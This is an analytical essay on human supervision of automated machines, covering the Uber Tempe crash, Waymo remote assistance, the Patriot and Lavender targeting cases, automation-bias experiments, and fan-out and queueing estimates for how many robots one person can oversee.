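A vehicle doing 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. Suppose a remote supervisor has a button that applies the brakes. The picture takes a quarter of a second to reach her, about what Waymo reported for its overseas assistants, and her command takes as long to get back. If *v* is the speed and *a* the braking, the vehicle travels

distance = *v* × (delay + response time) + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

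before it stops. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the last part is 13.8 metres. The rest depends on how quickly she responds.

| Her response time | During the delay | During her response | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (already watching, expecting trouble) | 6.9 m | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 35 m |
| 3 seconds (average for drivers in simulators) | 6.9 m | 41.7 m | 13.8 m | 62 m |
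| 7 seconds (fully distracted) | 6.9 m | 97.2 m | 13.8 m | 118 m |

Network delay accounts for a fifth of the distance a machine travels before the brakes come on if its supervisor is alert, and hardly matters if she isn't. Regulators who set a maximum delay but do nothing to keep supervisors attentive are therefore addressing the smaller problem, except where someone is steering the machine. Speed also matters a great deal. A warehouse robot at walking pace covers only about five metres in the three and a half seconds between the first sign of danger and the brakes coming on, but that is enough to hit a worker kneeling two metres in front of it.

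### What happened in Tempe

The most thorough public record of a safety driver failing to take over in time is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which covers Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was on its second lap of a test route at about 45 mph, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

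| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Kept to its route | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
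| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the lane, and planned to steer round | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in its path, and held off braking for one second | Looked up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

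The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber trained the drivers for these encounters with motorised dummies.

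Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when it began. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, which is less than a quarter of the shortest average takeover time in the studies. That was too late to help, so she had to see the danger for herself.

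She could have intervened in time. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest glance of the trip, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

NTSB calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with the woman in clear view under streetlights. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time, and one who saw the woman as early as the radar did would have had 3.5 seconds. NTSB rounds this to between two and four seconds. Its estimates look slightly cautious, because the car left the bend 243 feet away and needed about 73 feet to stop at its full braking of 0.92 g, which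 allows roughly 2.6 seconds. That is still slightly less than the three-second average from the simulator studies. But that average includes distracted people, and Uber's rules required its safety drivers to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, so NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe seems right.

### The safeguards Uber removed

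The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

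These results may overstate the system's performance, since Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. But a British testing firm that staged the crash with a dummy also found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, so the technical obstacle wasn't permanent.

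Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. A tablet made the recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver and could then run more cars. Recording events on the tablet gave her an official reason to look away from the road.

Uber also rarely checked what its safety drivers were doing. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors usually watched the recordings only after somebody reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Eighteen is a lot for occasional checks on a workforce that numbered 254 in Tempe at the time of the crash, and managers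 should have realized that the rule wasn't working.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The driver, not Uber, later faced a criminal charge. The NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but that description only partly fits. The people in Parasuraman's experiment missed failures while doing other tasks the experimenters had assigned, whereas she was watching television against company rules. The car had also been back in automated mode for only 19 minutes, less than the half-hour in which Mackworth's volunteers performed best.

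The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that attentive people can't supervise a self-driving car, but much better evidence that a company can't assume they will be attentive. The individual view and the company view are both right about this crash. The operator was distracted, but Uber could have foreseen that, had the recordings to detect it, and had switched off the equipment most likely to make up for it.

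### Do the remedies work?

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it fitted a camera that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds and reports the lapse to a supervisor. If a chime had sounded three seconds into the Tempe driver's last glance away from the road and she had looked up at once, she would have seen the woman about three seconds before impact instead of one, which might well have been enough time to avoid hitting her. The report to the supervisor is probably more useful, because it would have revealed the driver's habit months earlier. But eye tracking can't tell whether someone staring at the road is thinking about something else, and Klein and Feltmate count that kind of lapse among the possible causes of the decline. A chime also wouldn't help someone who is responsible for 20 screens and is attentively watching the wrong one.

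Uber also cut the time its safety drivers could spend driving from ten hours a day to four, and required a break after two hours instead of four and a half. This should reduce tiredness, but NTSB found no evidence of fatigue in the Tempe crash. The limits also don't match the research well, since most of the decline in attention usually happens within 35 minutes. Frequent breaks look more promising than short shifts. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Mackworth's pattern of half an hour on and half an hour off also worked, but it would need two people for every post, and only the employer can approve that expense.

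Uber also put a second person back in the car, in the passenger seat. The NTSB values a colleague both for watching the road and for reminding the driver of their job. The Tempe driver probably would not have streamed a show for 39 minutes with somebody beside her. A second person helps less when the driver sincerely trusts the automation too much. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit made about as many automation errors as people working alone, presumably because both crew members trusted the same instruments. Uber's second person also has to look after the tablet, so for part of the time only one person is watching the road.

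The only remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's attention is a machine that can stop safely without help. Arizona's rules got this backwards. From March 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to declare that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system failed, but a company with a safety driver on board did not.

A safe stop works only if the machine detects that something is wrong, and Uber's system reported no fault that evening. A car that doesn't detect its own failure needs emergency braking that doesn't depend on the main software's interpretation of the sensor data, which is roughly what the Volvo's own system offered. Uber's later software also brakes at once in an emergency, even if braking can only make the collision less severe. The company reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a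 one-mile loop, and the result may not hold at 45 mph.

A stopped machine can still be in the way, as San Francisco's stranded taxis were. But a person dealing with one usually has minutes instead of seconds to find out what went wrong before letting it move again.

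## Does approving a machine's proposal count as a decision?

Some machines need a person's input before they act. A driverless car waits for a remote assistant to answer a question, a targeting program requests an officer's approval of a name, and a warehouse robot stays still until a supervisor presses a button. The person doesn't have to watch a screen for problems, because the machine determines when they are consulted and what they are asked. The risk is that automation bias leads them to approve a proposal without applying their own judgment.

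An approval also records who gave it. It is fair to hold that person responsible if they made a real decision, but otherwise the record can obscure the responsibility of whoever wrote the question or set the pace of the work.

### What a real decision needs

Someone who approves a proposal needs:

- information that doesn't come from the machine's own conclusion, such as a camera picture or a witness
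- enough time to look at it
- the power to refuse without being punished for the delay
- a record of what they saw and answered.

A person can decide perfectly well without a record, but nobody could later tell that decision from a reflex.

Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who sees only the program's summary can't tell which. If she refuses one in ten at random, she blocks about 10 wrong proposals and 90 right ones, and a tenth of what she approves is still wrong. A second officer has her own evidence. She catches 80 of the 100 errors and mistakenly refuses 45 of the 900 sound proposals, which leaves 20 errors among 875 approvals, or 2.3%. An approval therefore improves on the machine only if

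P(refuse | proposal wrong) > P(refuse | proposal right)

An officer's refusal rate doesn't show how carefully she reviews the machine's proposals. She may approve almost all of them because the machine is usually right, or refuse many of them carelessly.

The warehouse supervisor had the means to decide, but by the twelfth alarm she was pressing the approval button whether or not anyone was in the aisle.

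### A school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented case on the road. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty, oncoming Waymo car stopped, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

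The assistant seems to have had most of what a decision needs, though that doesn't guarantee a good one. According to Waymo (2024), its assistants can watch and rewind live footage from the car's cameras and see a 3D model of what the car perceives. The car was stopped with no passengers, so there was no obvious hurry. The assistant could have answered "Yes", and the question and answer are on record.

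The wording of the question may have contributed to the problem. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" is ambiguous. It is also phrased as a question of fact, with no mention that the answer might send the car past a bus full of children. The NTSB hasn't said how long the assistant looked, what the pictures showed, or whether the assistant knew what the car would do next.

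Waymo would say the assistant didn't make the decision. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes assistants as giving advice that the car can use or reject. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car stays "in charge". His argument fits the Austin case well, because the car had stopped on its own and moved off after the assistant answered.

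But if the car can reject advice, it should have done so here. A mistaken "No" could have killed a child, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have delayed the car by perhaps half a minute. The designers could have made the car wait until its own sensors detected the stop arms folding. On that reasoning, both the assistant and the manufacturer bear some responsibility.

All of this is preliminary. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. The board opened its investigation on 23 January and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its findings may not appear before early 2027.

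The assistant's mistake also can't explain all the cases of Waymo cars passing school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, attributes the problem to software. Cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes drove on because the software treated them as blocking it. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether that fix was adequate, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

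### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers operating the American Patriot air-defence system had far less time. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers track and classify objects in the sky, and the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 Hornet, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that a third battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

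The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry, published in 2004, found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little access to anyone with a fuller picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

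US Central Command blamed a faulty identification transponder on the Tornado. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, it also found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Both findings can be true. But if the crew followed the rules, the rules set a very low standard for their approval, and the people who wrote them have more to explain than the crew does.

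In the Hornet's case, it isn't clear that anyone approved the shot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, headquarters told one battery to bring its launchers to ready. The crew had agreed only to prepare for an attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

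The main American inquiry came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. According to SpaceNews, which cites a public summary of the classified report, the panel concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor identification systems and the lack of a way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

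According to the panel's summary, Patriot's operating method was designed for heavy missile attacks, and its crews had learned to trust the software. But Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended, and the batteries engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt a lone track, even from a very accurate machine.

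Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, also argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* for much stricter firing rules if Patriot couldn't distinguish a plane from a missile. He reasoned that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was friendly.

Under stricter rules, a crew that waits for confirmation may let a real missile through. The panel still called Patriot a "substantial success" for shooting down the nine. Automatic firing at ballistic missiles is easy to defend, because they leave very little time and don't fly like aircraft. An anti-radiation missile is harder to tell from a plane, and the crew believed one was coming for them. But the weakness in identification was an old one. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel, which called the weakness "not exactly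 a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Even the time available is disputed in the case of Lavender, a program that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had told him. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost as a human decision. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

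The army acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this description. According to The Cove, the army called the program a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and dismissed the magazine's figures as "baseless in fact". It also said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

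Outside researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt the 20-second figure, writing in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders would accept.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because six officers could describe their own units accurately without describing the whole army, and a written requirement to examine each target doesn't show that busy analysts did so. The army hasn't published the approval logs, which might show whether they did if they recorded which sources an analyst opened, for how long, and how often the analyst rejected a proposal.

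The two accounts place responsibility on different people, but neither makes the junior officer at the screen look like the main decision-maker. If officers really did check only that the target was a man, their approval was almost worthless, since a man listed by mistake passes that check as easily as a militant does. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each, and senior officers would have known which they had staffed for. If Kahn and colleagues are right, analysts may have had time to think, but they were applying a threshold that someone above them had set. The commander is then responsible for choosing how many mistakes to accept.

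### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experiments can show how often people follow bad advice, because the researchers know which advice is bad. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an imaginary military task, telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI program or human analyst, and could change their answer.

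They changed it 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

That may be so, but the figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, which is the purpose of advice. The participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to a machine.

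Kahn and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in a newer experiment. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, people could check the answer by eye. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and AI background.

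Military education may explain the gap, as the researchers suggest. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had a bonus mark at stake, which is a very different situation from that of a Patriot crew that thinks a missile is coming.

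Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told that it was still in testing. Chance determined whether the advice was right, so this information influenced the cadets even though it had no bearing on the aircraft on the screen. The result is therefore weaker evidence of well-judged trust than Kahn and colleagues suggest, though the same behaviour might be well judged in a real unit.

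People made the opposite mistake more often. In about 45% of the rounds the researchers compared, both cadets and civilians stuck to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. Kahn and colleagues point to the *Vincennes*, whose combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner before the crew shot it down. A rule that simply encourages officers to distrust the machine would therefore also lead to deaths.

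All the participants in these two experiments answered before they saw the advice. Most real approvers see the machine's proposal first, which may be more dangerous. In a 2023 experiment in Germany, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

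The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but some evidence suggests that the order matters. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it than when they were simply given the advice with an explanation. Participants also liked the first three designs less. Waymo could apply the idea with little effort by showing the assistant the camera picture and asking what the bus's lights and stop arms are doing, without first proposing an answer.

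### Five procedures for a 90-second decision

A 2026 article in The Cove imagines an Australian commander at 2:47 a.m. with 90 seconds to approve a strike. An ally's AI has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, analysts she has never met built the case, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes five procedures as remedies, offered as examples for units to try. It reports no tests of them, though there is evidence for some of them from other work.

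The first is a spoken exchange in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers in much the same way, which catches misheard numbers but doesn't show whether the instruction was sensible. Reading the confidence score aloud also adds no independent information, and the West Point result suggests that it could make the commander trust the machine more, whether or not the score means anything. To judge the score, she would need to know how often targets with that score had turned out to be wrong.

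A flag on doubtful data would warn the commander that the source is unknown, that an ally supplied the data, or that someone has recently updated the model. Under the proposal, the flag changes the paperwork and triggers a review but doesn't stop the strike, so it helps the next commander more than her. If most recommendations come from allies, most will carry a flag, and officers may soon ignore it as the warehouse supervisor ignored her alarm. The flag would be more useful if it required someone to find a second source.

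The third proposal is to add a second approver for the riskier strikes. In the closest thing to a direct test, a cockpit experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, a second crew member didn't help. If two officers each independently catch 80% of the machine's wrong proposals, only 4% get past both, but 20% get through if the officers look at the same summary and miss the same errors. The second officer should therefore see the underlying evidence and give an answer before hearing the first officer's.

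The fourth is a script for the legal officer. Its first question, the best of the set, is whether the target is lawful on the evidence "we hold, independent of the AI." But the script has five questions, which leaves six seconds for each. Surgical checklists are a rough guide to what such scripts achieve. A 2009 study found that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant improvement after checklists became compulsory there. One explanation is that people can tick the boxes without having the conversation the checklist is meant to start. A lawyer who has no evidence beyond the AI's summary would have to answer "no" to the first question, and the script helps only if that answer stops the strike.

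Review after the strike has better support. A 2013 analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples and found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average, although few of the tasks resembled approving a strike. The Cove's version would record the model, its confidence, the human checks and any flags, and pass the results to higher headquarters. The review should also cover refused targets, because otherwise nobody can tell whether officers refuse wrong proposals more often than right ones. Units could also insert known errors into exercises, as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners.

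None of the five gives the commander more time, which is what she lacks most. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. That takes longer than 90 seconds unless someone has done it beforehand.

US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, with help from AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Armies may argue that this pace leaves no time for independent checks, but spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Some targets would move away in those ten minutes, and some checks would take far longer. But when a target has been on a list for days, an approval in seconds reflects how many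 analysts the commander assigned, and she can be held responsible for that.

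## How many machines can one person supervise?

The number of robots assigned to a supervisor limits how much care she can take with each one. With 20 robots, she has at most three minutes an hour for each, however conscientious she is. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to judge how many robots one person can reasonably supervise.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use two quantities to estimate the fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person takes to deal with it when it needs help.

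Suppose a warehouse robot runs for 38 minutes between alarms, and the supervisor takes two minutes to check each alarm. While one robot runs by itself, she has time to deal with 38 ÷ 2 = 19 others. Counting the first robot as well, she can supervise 20:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), set out an early version of this equation and showed how to measure its terms. By this equation, a company could raise the fan-out from 20 to 39 either with robots that run twice as long between alarms or with a display that lets the supervisor check each alarm in one minute.

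Olsen and Wood also tried the idea on simulated robots searching an area. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though they thought this number depended heavily on the task.

### What happens when alarms overlap

The formula assumes that each alarm sounds just as the supervisor finishes with the last one. She would then be busy every second of the shift and no robot would ever wait. Real alarms come at irregular intervals, so some robots have to queue. If requests arrive at random and vary a good deal in length, the average wait for one supervisor is

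wait = average length of a request × workload ÷ (1 − workload)

where workload is the share of her time that the requests take up. With two-minute requests, the results are:

| | 50% workload | 90% workload |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 15 | 27 |
| Average wait | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Chance of waiting more than 5 minutes | 14% | 70% |

Requests rise by 80%, but the wait becomes nine times as long. The supervisor's idle time keeps the queue short, so a manager who sees her idle for half her shift may wrongly conclude that she can take on many more robots.

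In a small fleet the queue can't grow quite as long, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't sound another alarm. Even so, if the 20 warehouse robots stop at random, the same theory gives an average wait of about six minutes, with three or four robots out of action at any moment. With ten robots, the average wait is less than a minute and a half.

A low average workload does not show that one person can safely supervise several robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a robot needed human help while learning four handling tasks. It estimates that one person looking after ten such robots would be busy between 9% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not show how many alerts could come at once or how long the waits could be.

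### Problems that nobody notices

A machine may also wait because its supervisor doesn't know it needs attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured both kinds of delay. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The drones flew themselves, but the supervisors had to fix their routes and, in most versions of the display, tell them when to arm and fire.

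Problems that nobody had noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, far more than queues did. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a warehouse robot waits an average of three minutes before the supervisor attends to it, her fan-out drops from 20 to 38 ÷ 5 + 1, or about nine. In the experiment, this correction for waiting time reduced the estimates by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest reduction was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in advance and recommended changes to the schedule, but people who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

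The percentages are rough, because only three people used each version and everyone supervised four drones. The new formula also counts the time a machine spends in a queue as lost, even though the supervisor is helping another machine. But most of the waiting occurred while supervisors were idle because they hadn't noticed a problem, so the main finding doesn't depend on how queue time is counted.

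Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. On that basis, the warehouse supervisor should have 14 robots, not 20, even before allowing for missed alarms.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

A newer experiment, reported in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), varied the size of the fleet. Six experienced drone pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature city with their drones flying through it. The drones inspected five simulated buildings by themselves. The pilots launched them after charging, rerouted them, and steered them by hand when they lost satellite positioning or came too close to something. Each pilot flew three seven-minute missions, with five, ten and fifteen drones, in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilot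 what was happening.

Before the main test, they estimated from trial runs that each drone would need help about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average. That gives a fan-out of 10.6. Each drone therefore takes up about 9.4% of the pilot's time, which gives the workloads in the first row below.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload implied by the estimate | 47% | 94% | 141% |
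| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Pilots' own rating of workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

At ten drones, the number the formula recommends, the pilots already knew much less about which drones were in trouble and why. The 70% limit would have allowed only seven. The estimate also optimistically assumed that a pilot needs five seconds to understand a drone's situation before acting. If pilots need 20 seconds to do this for launches and manual control, the fan-out also drops to about seven.

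Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of what is going on, but the study's scores better support the lower end of that range. With six pilots and short missions, the study can't establish a precise limit. One licensed pilot said that ten "will be pushing it" and that he would attempt fifteen only in a simulator. Companies that look only at output may still be tempted to use fifteen drones, which inspected far more than five did (last row of the table).

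### A hundred robots in a mock town

One person can supervise many more machines if they don't deal with them one at a time. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that a single person can. The evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. In November 2021, at an army training site in Kentucky, two people took turns commanding a mixed swarm of flying and wheeled robots through a virtual-reality headset. On the main test days the swarm had between 81 and 93 real robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

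The commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as telling a set of drones to survey a building, and software chose the drones and planned their routes. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains how this raises fan-out. If giving an order to 20 drones takes a minute, the interaction time is three seconds per drone.

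Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. But the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload, even though the job is largely visual. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Other people changed the batteries and watched for safety hazards on the ground.

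The longest overload lasted just over four minutes and happened while the communications network was failing. Later in the same shift, the commander launched a mission while the display wasn't receiving the robots' positions. Some drones soon began falling out of the sky, and the commander couldn't order the others of that type home until the data returned. One person's ability to direct 100 robots therefore depended heavily on working software.

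The trial also took place in a mock town with safety staff on hand, where losing a few cheap drones mattered little. A delivery company can't accept a drone falling on a street. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can direct a large group of machines, but only weak evidence that they can protect the public from each one.

### Forty-three cars for each assistant

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each assistant. The assistants answer requests from the whole fleet, so no one assistant watches 43 cars.

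Sharing requests among many people greatly shortens the wait. If one person is busy 90% of the time with two-minute requests, the average wait is 18 minutes. If 70 people are equally busy but share a single queue, the average wait is about five seconds, because somebody is nearly always about to become free. Waymo's real wait will differ, since not every assistant can take every request. But by this calculation, 43 cars per assistant could work well on a normal day, even if one assistant working alone with 43 cars would be overwhelmed.

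Judging an assistant's workload from the ratio still requires knowing how often the cars request help. If each car makes one 30-second request an hour, 43 cars take up about 21 minutes of an assistant's hour. If each makes three, they take up about 65 minutes, and the queue never clears. Waymo's other figures don't show which rate is closer to the real one. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant works. At 30 seconds a request, assistants could stay under 70% workload even if the cars requested help every five miles. If requests are much rarer, assistants could be idle most of the day.

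All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to say how often their vehicles get remote help. According to *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, Waymo calls this rate a trade secret that would show competitors how mature its technology is. The company says that a typical exchange lasts only seconds and that a car usually solves the problem by itself before an assistant answers. If so, the assistants have less work than the number of requests suggests. A regulator could check these claims without publishing the rate.

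Drone companies may go well beyond 43 machines per person. James McDanolds, who runs a drone-training school, told AIN that under the FAA's proposed Part 108 one person could be in charge of tens or hundreds of aircraft. He had previously worked under a waiver that let a delivery company's team fly up to ten aircraft at night, and he said the team had to think like air traffic controllers.

To supervise 100 drones and stay below 70% workload, a flight coordinator could spend at most 25 seconds an hour on each. The drones in the *FleetScape* experiment each needed more than five and a half minutes an hour. Parcel delivery is probably easier than flying close to buildings with unreliable satellite positioning, but delivery drones would have to need only about one-thirteenth as much attention.

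### When one fault stops many machines

All these estimates assume that machines run into problems independently of one another. That assumption failed during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests came in a "concentrated spike", a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

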